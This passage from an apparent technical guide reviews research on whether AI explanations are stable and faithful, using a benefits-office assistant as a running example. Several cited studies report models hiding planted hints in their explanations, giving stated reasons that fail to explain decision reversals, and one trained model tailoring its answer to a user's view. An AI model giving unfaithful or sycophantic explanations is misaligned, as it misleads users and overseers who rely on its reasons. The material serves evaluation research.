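Much of the concern about unstable explanations goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They searched for barely visible changes to a photograph that kept the classifier's label the same but altered the importance map as much as possible. In one case, the classifier still labelled the picture "trailer truck", but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

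Even random changes altered the explanations. The researchers took 512 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by a small fixed amount. For all three methods tested, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The random changes mostly affected small patches of the maps and left their overall shape alone, so the maps looked more stable than one would expect from that figure.

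The cause can be pictured with a folded sheet of paper, whose height is the model's score and whose slope is the explanation. A short step across a fold hardly changes the height, but the slope may point in another direction. A model that only adds up weighted inputs has no folds, so its gradient explanation is the same everywhere.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient maps for both photographs may be correct. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, so if both are correct, they differ because the network's sensitivity differs.

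### Comparing reasons written in words

Importance scores are numbers, so software can subtract one from another. To compare two written reasons, a tester has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Consider three reasons the assistant might give:

- "Your income of 1,850 euros is within the limit."
- "You earn less than the maximum allowed."
- "Your income of 1,850 euros is not within the limit."

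The Jaccard score, a common measure of word overlap, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words in them. The first and third reasons score 0.90 because they share nine of ten words, even though they contradict each other, while the first and second make the same point but score only 0.07 because the one word they share is "the".

This is a general problem, because people can reverse a statement by changing one word but usually change most of the words when they restate it. In the texts collected for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewrites averaged about 0.06.

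Similarity scores based on embeddings can fail in the same way. Frias audited a safeguard meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It accepted any rewrite whose embedding similarity to the original was at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug…" and scored 0.96. The safeguard accepted all 56 harmful rewrites in the audit.

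*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives a similar example with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models placed it closer to its negation than to a headline that people had judged almost identical in meaning, and the ninth scored the two equally. Embeddings usually do better, placing the paraphrase closer than the negation for 77% of the pairs that people rated most similar. But they failed to do so for the other 23%, which makes them an unreliable way to check whether a reason has been reversed.

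A better approach first extracts the factors that each reason cites. The benefits assistant has few such factors, so a person or a language model can record whether each reason mentions income, residence or something else. The tester then checks whether matching claims entail each other, as for paraphrased questions. This should distinguish "your income is below 2,000 euros" from "your income is at most 2,000 euros", which differ for an applicant whose income is exactly 2,000 euros.

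Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, turn this into a distance. A model estimates the probability $p$ that claim $c$ entails claim $c'$ and the reverse, and the distance between the claims is

$$d(c,c')=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(c\Rightarrow c')+p(c'\Rightarrow c)\big]$$

Software pairs up the claims in the two reasons to make the total distance as small as possible, adding 1 for each unpaired claim, then divides that total by the number of claims in the longer reason. Suppose one reason cites income and residence and the other cites only income, with entailment probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94 between the income claims. The income pair adds 0.05 and the unpaired residence claim adds 1, so the distance between the reasons is 1.05 divided by 2, or about 0.53.

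The method was designed for step-by-step mathematical solutions, so it requires the claims to appear in the same order. If the assistant cited residence before income in one explanation and after it in the other, the distance between them would be about 1, the maximum. For the benefits assistant, the tester should drop the order requirement.

The entailment model can also make mistakes. Frias tried one as a replacement for the safeguard. On the first set of texts, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a harmful one in 83% of comparisons. On a second set, written separately, it did so in only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both sets were small, but a person should check a sample of these verdicts too.

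Listing factors is not enough, because two reasons can mention the same factors and weigh them in opposite ways:

- "Although you have lived here long enough, your income is too high."
- "Although your income is low enough, you have not lived here long enough."

Both mention income and residence, so comparing only the factors mentioned would show a perfect match. The tester should also record whether each factor counts for or against approval and which one decided the case. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, recording separately whether a model's reason expresses an interpretation and whether that interpretation governed the verdict. The tester can also check whether the reason supports the decision at all. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o labelled each pair of verdict and reason "consistent", "contradiction"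 or "unclear", without judging whether the verdict was right. For the benefits assistant, this check would catch the refusal in the third row of the opening table.

### How often the most important word changes

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the software company Workday, reports one of the larger recent experiments on computed explanations. The experiment compared two types of language model. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text and assign it a label. Two Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models are decoders, the type behind chatbots. All six models classified film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic.

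To explain a label, the researchers removed one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in the label fell. The word with the largest fall was the top word. They then altered each text in six ways, at three levels of severity, and counted how often the top word changed. Across 64,800 cases it changed 47.0% of the time for encoders and 12.5% for decoders. But the rate depended heavily on the kind of change:

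| Change to the text | Top word changed, encoders | Top word changed, decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 2.7–3.0% | 2.1–2.2% |

Only the last row covers changes that clearly preserve the meaning, and under those changes both types of model were stable, to nearly the same degree. Deleting words can remove the top word. The three severity levels deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of words, so such removals alone could account for up to about 12 points of each figure in the first row.

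Explanations changed even when the label stayed the same. BERT kept its label in over 99% of cases, but its top word still changed in 47.1% of those. Zhang and colleagues report that when they applied such models to personnel and financial compliance cases, auditors objected because correcting a typo significantly changed the reason given for a risk flag. The choice of explanation method was probably not the main cause of the instability, since LIME was even less stable than removing single words in a smaller comparison on BERT.

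The gap between encoders and decoders is harder to interpret. The decoders had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and the encoders about 100 million, so size could explain the gap as well as design could. Among the decoders, the largest was also the most stable, at 8.3%. The scoring may also have favoured very confident models. The procedure breaks ties for the top word by picking the leftmost. If a model's confidence rounds to 100% whichever word is missing, every word scores zero and the leftmost is picked both times. That would count as a stable explanation although it explains nothing, and restricting the comparison to unchanged labels doesn't rule it out.

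*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found a smaller effect of paraphrasing. A stability score for SHAP explanations of BERT fell from 0.110 on original film reviews to 0.095 on paraphrases, a statistically significant drop.

### Explaining a recommendation

The same Workday researchers tested written explanations in *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026). They had four models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters explain why a shop recommended an item, given the customer's browsing history. The customers and items were artificial. For 20 customers, they altered the history in five ways at five levels of severity, for instance by adding random items, shuffling the order or replacing some items with others from different categories. This produced 2,000 pairs of explanations.

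The paper scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 by combining four measures: overall word use, shared keywords, shared phrases and length. Average scores ranged from 0.492 for the two smallest models to 0.532 for the largest, which the paper calls moderate robustness.

These scores don't show how much the altered histories affected the explanations. The measure labelled "semantic" compares word counts, so it would give a low score to a faithful rewording and fail to detect a reversal of meaning. There is also no baseline score for two explanations of the same unaltered history. If a model words its explanation differently each time, that score might also be about 0.5. This is plausible because the average barely changed with severity, from 0.533 for the mildest changes to 0.524 for the most severe. If the altered histories were the main cause of the differences, larger alterations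 should have had a larger effect.

Some of the changes to explanations were also correct. One explanation cited a customer's "recent trend toward summer clothing". After the researchers shuffled the dates, that trend was no longer in the data, and the explanation cited the customer's overall taste in fashion instead. The researchers say a score near 0.5 should not count as failure, because explanations ought to change when preferences change.

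In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) avoided the problem of comparing free text by having models name the attribute that mattered most in a decision. Each model chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. Every problem was run twelve times, three times in each of four layouts. Across eight model settings, including GPT-5-mini with and without extended reasoning, two runs of the same problem agreed on the choice 73% of the time and on the most important attribute 62% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would give 25% agreement. Both figures reflect random variation between runs as well as the effect of layout.

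### Must a good explanation be stable?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons why an explanation must stay consistent when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is valid for one case should remain roughly valid for very similar cases, and people often want to apply an explanation to similar cases. A refused applicant who is told "your income is too high" will reasonably expect the same reason to apply next month if nothing has changed.

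However, a stable explanation can be worthless, like that of the assistant that refuses everyone and always cites the income limit. Computed explanations can also be stable yet uninformative. SmoothGrad, for example, averages a model's gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), the resulting scores cannot change faster than a limit of

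$$L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. Doubling the spread halves the limit. With a wide enough spread, every applicant would get almost the same scores, which would say little about any one of them.

Freedman and Toni's results also show that a more repeatable explanation need not be a more accurate one. They tried a second method, in which the model scored how decisive each attribute was. The top-scoring attribute agreed across runs 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the attribute the model named directly. But when they estimated from each model's past choices which attribute drove a decision, the two methods matched that estimate about equally often, at 56% and 57%.

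An explanation can also change without being wrong, because several true reasons may support one decision. If an applicant earns 2,600 euros and has six months' residence, the assistant might cite income for one wording and residence for another. In less rigid decisions, too, it is common for two factors to matter almost equally. Freedman and Toni's models named a different attribute from the one estimated to have contributed most 42% of the time when two attributes had contributed almost equally to a choice, but only 11% of the time when one clearly dominated.

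An incomplete reason is still a problem for the benefits office. An applicant who is told only about income might reduce their working hours, apply again and be refused over residence. To prevent this, the office can require the assistant to name every condition the applicant fails. Citing income alone is then an error under either wording of the question, and the tester no longer has to treat a switch between true reasons as a special case.

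The strictest form of the stability requirement would also penalise honest explanations. If the swap really leads the assistant to weigh residence more heavily, an unchanged explanation would hide the fault. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the right standard depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on its output, including accidental ones, while someone trying to understand the subject matter may prefer an explanation that leaves those out. A tester looking for faults has the same need as someone debugging.

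The assistant's reason doesn't have to stay the same after a harmless edit, but it must be true of the applicant, support the decision and name every condition that decided it. If a reason meets those requirements but still changes, the tester can check whether the assistant's basis for the decision changed too by varying the income or residence in each wording and seeing whether the decision changes.

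## Whether the stated reason predicts the next answer

Suppose the benefits assistant refuses an applicant called Anna, who earns 2,600 euros and has 14 months' residence, and writes "Your income is above 2,000 euros." If income really decided the case, lowering it to 1,900 euros should bring approval, and changing the name should make no difference. The tester can make these changes and see what happens:

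| Change to Anna's application | Decision the reason implies | What the opposite decision would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 1,900 euros | Approve | Income did not decide the case, or was not the only obstacle |
| Income of 3,000 euros | Refuse | The assistant doesn't apply the limit it cites |
| Residence of 30 months | Refuse | Residence counted too, and the reason left it out |
| Name changed to "Amira" | Refuse | The name counted, and the reason left it out |

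A vague reason doesn't predict how these changes will affect the answer, so no result could contradict it. A false reason could fail this test even if the AI gives it consistently.

### Predictions with and without the reason

Someone who knows the benefit rule could fill in the middle column of that table without reading the assistant's reason. The test therefore has to measure what the reason adds to an observer's predictions. It works as follows:

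1. The assistant answers a source input and gives its reason.
2. The tester prepares an altered input, which researchers in this field call a counterfactual.
3. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the source input, the assistant's answer and the altered input, and predicts the assistant's next answer.
4. The observer makes the prediction again with the reason in view.
5. The assistant answers the altered input, and the tester scores both predictions.

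The observer has to predict what the assistant will do, even if the assistant is wrong. If the assistant says the limit is 1,500 euros, the observer should predict that it will refuse an eligible applicant on 1,800 euros. If it does refuse, the stated reason has helped the observer predict the answer, although the decision is a mistake. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which explanations help an observer make such predictions.

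Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as normalized simulatability gain (NSG). If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the reasons and $A_1$ the accuracy with them,

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without the reasons and 86% with them, the NSG is $0.06/0.20=0.30$, meaning the reasons removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means the reasons made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not change the observer's accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

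The score is a net figure, so in this example the reasons might have corrected ten predictions in every hundred and made four correct ones wrong. It is also unreliable when the observer already predicts well. One extra error, which lowers the observer from 98 correct predictions in 100 to 97, produces an NSG of −0.5.

### Planted hints

Much of the current concern about false reasons comes from tests in which researchers plant a hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. In a typical test, the researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model chooses B with the hint and another answer without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Often the explanation leaves out the hint and argues for B on the merits.

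Also in 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied simulatability to language models more generally, testing whether an explanation lets an observer predict a model's answers to related questions of any kind. They measured the observer's accuracy only with the explanation, so their score included correct predictions the observer could have made without it. Other researchers had corrected for this in 2020 by comparing accuracy with and without the explanation.

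Recent models still leave planted hints out of their explanations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, stories about personal disputes and added the user's opinion of who was to blame. When that opinion had strongly affected the verdict, the models acknowledged it in at most 1% of their explanations. When a hint in a multiple-choice question had strongly affected the answer, the smaller model acknowledged it 9% of the time and the larger one 38%.

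These tests give a clear answer because researchers know which hint they planted. But Mayne and colleagues point out that the newest models increasingly resist such hints, which leaves fewer affected answers to examine. And a model that admits to following a professor's opinion might still give false reasons when nobody has planted a hint.

### A test on 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues therefore tested explanations of ordinary decisions. They used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Newer models have since replaced most of them. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records, from which the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, a high income, an employee's departure or a bank customer's purchase. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

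The researchers turned each record into a short description, and the model gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. For the altered input, they chose another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. They built the pairs of dilemmas separately. With 1,000 pairs from each dataset, there were 7,000 in all. Five other language models served as observers, and the results below average over them:

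| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with NSG ranging from 11% to 37%. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason for longer made little difference.

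Results varied more by subject. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning its explanations made observers worse at predicting its answers.

Some of the remaining errors come from random variation in the answers, which no explanation can make fully predictable. To estimate how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal observer who always knows each model's most common answer. This observer would score 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores were 36% and 35%, so randomness explains about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

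Some of the benefit may have little to do with the content of the explanations. Without them, the observers expected too many changes. When the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer. With the explanation, the range fell to 12% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues describe this as the explanations correcting a bias, but any confident argument for the original answer might make an observer less likely to predict a change. A tester can check for this by scoring the pairs where the answer changed separately from those where it stayed the same.

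### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The label is somewhat too strong because it also covers cases where the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation, or where the model's answer happened to vary.

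In one of the dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing two male doctors, a male executive and another man inside it. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2's answer was to continue. Its stated reasons were that staying on course is "generally preferred over swerving" and that pedestrians deserve protection even when they cross illegally.

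The researchers then swapped the genders. Both of GPT-5.2's reasons still applied, but it now chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same reversal. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but the models' stated principles cannot explain either one.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign in the income and cancer datasets that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics, though such cases raise that suspicion. Highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed than when it did not. They were 83% more common when the change was to a cancer patient's radiation therapy, which is plainly relevant to the prediction. The misleading explanations seem to come more from the models' difficulty in describing how they used complicated medical and economic evidence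 than from any tendency to conceal prejudice.

### Another model's explanation works almost as well

A reason can help an observer without revealing anything particular to the model that gave it. If the observer doesn't know much about heart disease, a textbook paragraph on risk factors might improve the predictions too. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

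| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped observers more than a borrowed one, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what observers learned could have come from another model that saw only the question and the answer.

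In some cases, observers could predict a model's next answer from its own explanation but not from another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. When the researchers gave her more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet kept it. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's.

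In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth found a similar split between shared and specific information. They asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages, using a second question about the same passage as the altered input. GPT-5-mini, the observer, had to predict the exact answer. Reasons the models gave after answering raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 points, compared with 18 to 24 points for step-by-step reasoning written before answering.

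Seeing Llama 3 8B's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when predicting those of the two other models. Much of the benefit therefore came from facts about the passage rather than from information about how Llama decides. In one case, the reasoning noted that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The second question asked when that office was founded, so the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

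For the Qwen 3 models in Mayne and colleagues' study, the explanation written for the user was more helpful for predicting the next answer than the step-by-step reasoning that preceded the original answer. The reasoning was more than five times as long, and the prompt for the explanation asked specifically for the most important factors.

### Explaining unexpected behaviour

A prediction about heart disease comes with a short list of possible causes. When a chatbot makes a strange mistake in a long conversation, almost anything in the text might be responsible. Karvonen and colleagues built a procedure called CHIVE to investigate such cases:

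1. **Sample.** They run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test them, collects 30 new responses to each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
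4. **Verify.** A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One case involved a line of computer code that multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down and adds a number called "min". With 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B usually said 2 to 9. The agent's experiments traced the error to the names:

| Version of the code | Responses with the wrong range |
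|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 26 of 30 |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Original names, surrounding code removed | about 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each number does | about 73% |

Renaming the numbers almost eliminated the error, even though it doesn't change what the code does. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, which rules out that code as the cause. The intermediate result for "upper" and "lower" also fits the explanation, since those names suggest a range too.

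Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent after the edit, and as false if the difference was no more than 15 points. An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

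The researchers then gave the observer one of three tools for reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool answers questions about the activations, one describes them in words, and one breaks them down into labelled features. They scored the observer by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. None of the tools helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as observers either, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse.

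The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated a cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its descriptions could also mislead. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

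The models' own explanations did no better. The researchers asked the two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did and passed the replies to five observers of varying ability, none of whom were helped by them. After training on CHIVE's findings, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, and these helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest.

Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no to a question such as "If the numbers were renamed, would your description change?" After training, they predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same conversation. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen 3 8B just as well as Qwen learned to predict itself when both trained on the same data, so this ability doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge.

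### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped predict every model's answers, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit unless they trained the models, and then only for weak observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the tasks, since Mayne's study covers classification from structured records and theirs covers mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversation.

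The results for Qwen 3 8B, which appears in both studies, support this. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% on the structured records and dilemmas but did not help observers with unexpected behaviour. The second study switched off the model's reasoning, but that is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering and their explanations were among the most useful in the first study.

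How each study selected its cases probably matters too. A model that predicts heart disease from a patient's age and chest pain is likely to rely on factors that medical texts discuss, so a conventional explanation will often be roughly right. CHIVE instead selects behaviour that has no obvious explanation. When a model misreads code because of a name, for example, a conventional account of how the code works leaves out the cause.

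The observers also differed in how well they could predict without an explanation. Opus 4.8 could predict many of the edits' effects from the conversation alone, so an explanation could improve its predictions less. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two observers that predicted best without explanations gained about 5 points from them, and the other three gained 11 or 12.

For the benefits office, an ordinary refusal over income resembles the structured records, so the stated reason will probably be some help in predicting the next answer. The reason is least likely to help when a refusal depends on the order of two sentences, because that resembles the CHIVE cases, and this is where the tester most needs help.

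### People became more confident than accurate

Language models made the predictions in these experiments, but applicants and caseworkers are people. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of general-knowledge questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance.

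The volunteers predicted answers well when the altered question matched a criterion stated in the explanation, but badly when the explanation was persuasive but irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so one volunteer wrongly predicted that it would call police work dangerous.

The type of edit also affected the result. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by 6 points when the altered question included extra background facts, but lowered it by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. When language models were the observers, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Any single figure for how much explanations help is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the edits and the observer. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may give better explanations of their answers.

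### Training models to give more useful reasons

If observers can score explanations, developers can train models on the scores. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for step-by-step reasoning that let an observer predict the models' answers to altered questions. When the reasoning failed this test, the model had to rewrite it, for instance to mention that a hint had influenced the answer.

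The training worked well with planted hints, raising the score by about 35 points. This score combined how often the observer spotted hints that had changed the answer with how often it correctly ruled out hints that had not. In one set of logic questions, the observer spotted only 12% of the influential hints before training and 87% after. After training, it raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of the other hints, so the trained model had not simply learned to treat every hint as influential.

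The training rewards the model for admitting that a hint influenced it, but not for resisting the hint. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. The trained model reasons that eating it was inconsiderate, says it will adjust its answer to match her view, and then tells her it wasn't wrong. The answer is as sycophantic as it was before training, but readers of the model's reasoning can now see why it gave that answer.

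The benefits of training were narrow. On general questions without hints, observers' accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, since accuracy rose just as much for observers who never saw the reasoning. Training on either hints or general questions did not improve results on the other. Training also did little for hints that argue against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The largest Qwen model's score rose from 53 to 57 on these hints, compared with 34 to 72 on hints in favour of an answer.

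### Letting the model propose the edit

A tester can also ask the model what change would reverse its decision. If the assistant refuses Anna's application, it might reply, "I would have approved the application if your income had been 1,200 euros." This is a counterfactual self-explanation, and the tester can check it without an observer by resubmitting the application with that income.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a film review or judged whether one sentence followed from another, made a small edit meant to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited text. The study counted an edit as faithful if the answer changed. The share of faithful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

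The researchers also asked the model to identify the basis for its answer before editing. The edits were then smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they reversed the answer less often. A person reading these edits would probably have thought they were better explanations, although they were worse guides to what the model would do.

A successful edit shows that a change was enough to reverse the answer, but a smaller change might have worked too. The assistant would presumably approve Anna at 1,200 euros, but 2,000 euros would also have been enough, so the lower figure could mislead her about how far her income has to fall. Success may also reflect writing ability more than self-knowledge. If a model turns a scathing review into a glowing one, almost any competent classifier will change its answer. The tester can check by giving the edited text to other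 models. If they all change their answers too, the edit reveals little about the model that wrote it.

### From a good prediction to the true cause

A reason that helps an observer predict a model's answers doesn't necessarily state what decided them. It can also help by teaching the observer about the subject or by making a change seem less likely. The usual argument for treating simulatability as a measure of faithfulness is therefore invalid. It starts from the premise that a reason stating what decided the answer should help an observer predict what happens when that factor changes, and concludes that these reasons state what decided the answers because they help observers predict.

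A false reason can even predict very well if the factor it cites usually occurs together with the real one. Suppose the assistant refuses everyone who mentions owning a car and always cites a high income. In the office's files, most applicants who mention a car earn more than 2,000 euros:

| Income | Mentions a car | Prediction from the reason | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 euros | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
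| 1,800 euros | No | Approve | Approve |
| 2,600 euros | No | Refuse | Approve |
| 1,800 euros | Yes | Approve | Refuse |

If 90% of real applications match the first two rows, an observer who believes the stated reason will predict 90% of decisions correctly. Only cases like those in the last two rows show that the reason is wrong, and a tester who samples real applications will see few of them.

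An observer's prediction can be wrong even when the assistant's stated reason is true. The observer may have misunderstood the reason, or the assistant's answer may have varied at random. The reason may also be incomplete. For example, the assistant may tell an applicant that they fail the income condition without mentioning that they also fail the residence condition.

CHIVE's experiments support a causal claim more directly, because they change the suspected factor and measure the effect. In one, Qwen 3 8B was asked to choose two shows from a list. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30, although it was just as popular. Position was therefore the main cause, but only in the sense that changing it changes the choice. Karvonen and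 colleagues make no claim about the computation inside the model that produces the effect.

### Choosing the altered inputs

Real records keep the altered inputs realistic, but, as the car example shows, they also preserve links between factors that a tester may need to break. Editing one factor at a time breaks those links, but it can produce cases that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind on the cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after the age of 40. For the benefits assistant, by contrast, an applicant who earns 2,600 euros and has no car is realistic, so the tester can write that case even if the files contain few like it.

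An altered input can also differ too much from the original. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which a model says that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because it compares their weights. Asking next whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill tests whether the observer knows what the model believes about dollar bills. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to differ.

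If the observer can already predict the answer, the test reveals little about the reason. An observer who knows the benefit rule will expect refusal at 5,000 euros whatever the assistant writes. For their general questions, Hase and Potts kept only altered questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the right answer, so the observer had to rely on the model's reasoning. Selecting hard cases makes the test more sensitive, but the resulting accuracy no longer describes ordinary questions.

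Edits that change several things at once make a failure hard to interpret. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left something out, but this pair of cases doesn't show which of the two mattered.

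Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by removing edits that change more than one factor, and they lose about a tenth of their claims as a result. Mayne and colleagues object to changing only one factor at a time because a model may respond to a combination. A tester can address both concerns by running all four combinations of race and marital status several times, as with age and sex in the career-advice example.

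## What a test record must contain

Suppose the tester of the benefits assistant runs many of these tests and tells the office that the assistant passed 97% of them. An auditor who reads only that figure a year later cannot tell which version of the assistant was tested, whether any applicant had an income near 2,000 euros, or how many failures the tester dropped because the inputs looked odd. The figure can serve as assurance evidence only if a record lets an outsider see what the tester did, repeat it, and find out what the tester left out.

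### The claim and the pass criterion

A test record starts with the claim being tested. The claim should name which aspect of performance should stay stable and which perturbations the system has to withstand, as in "the decision stays the same when the applicant reorders the facts". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on both, so "the assistant is robust" is too vague to test.

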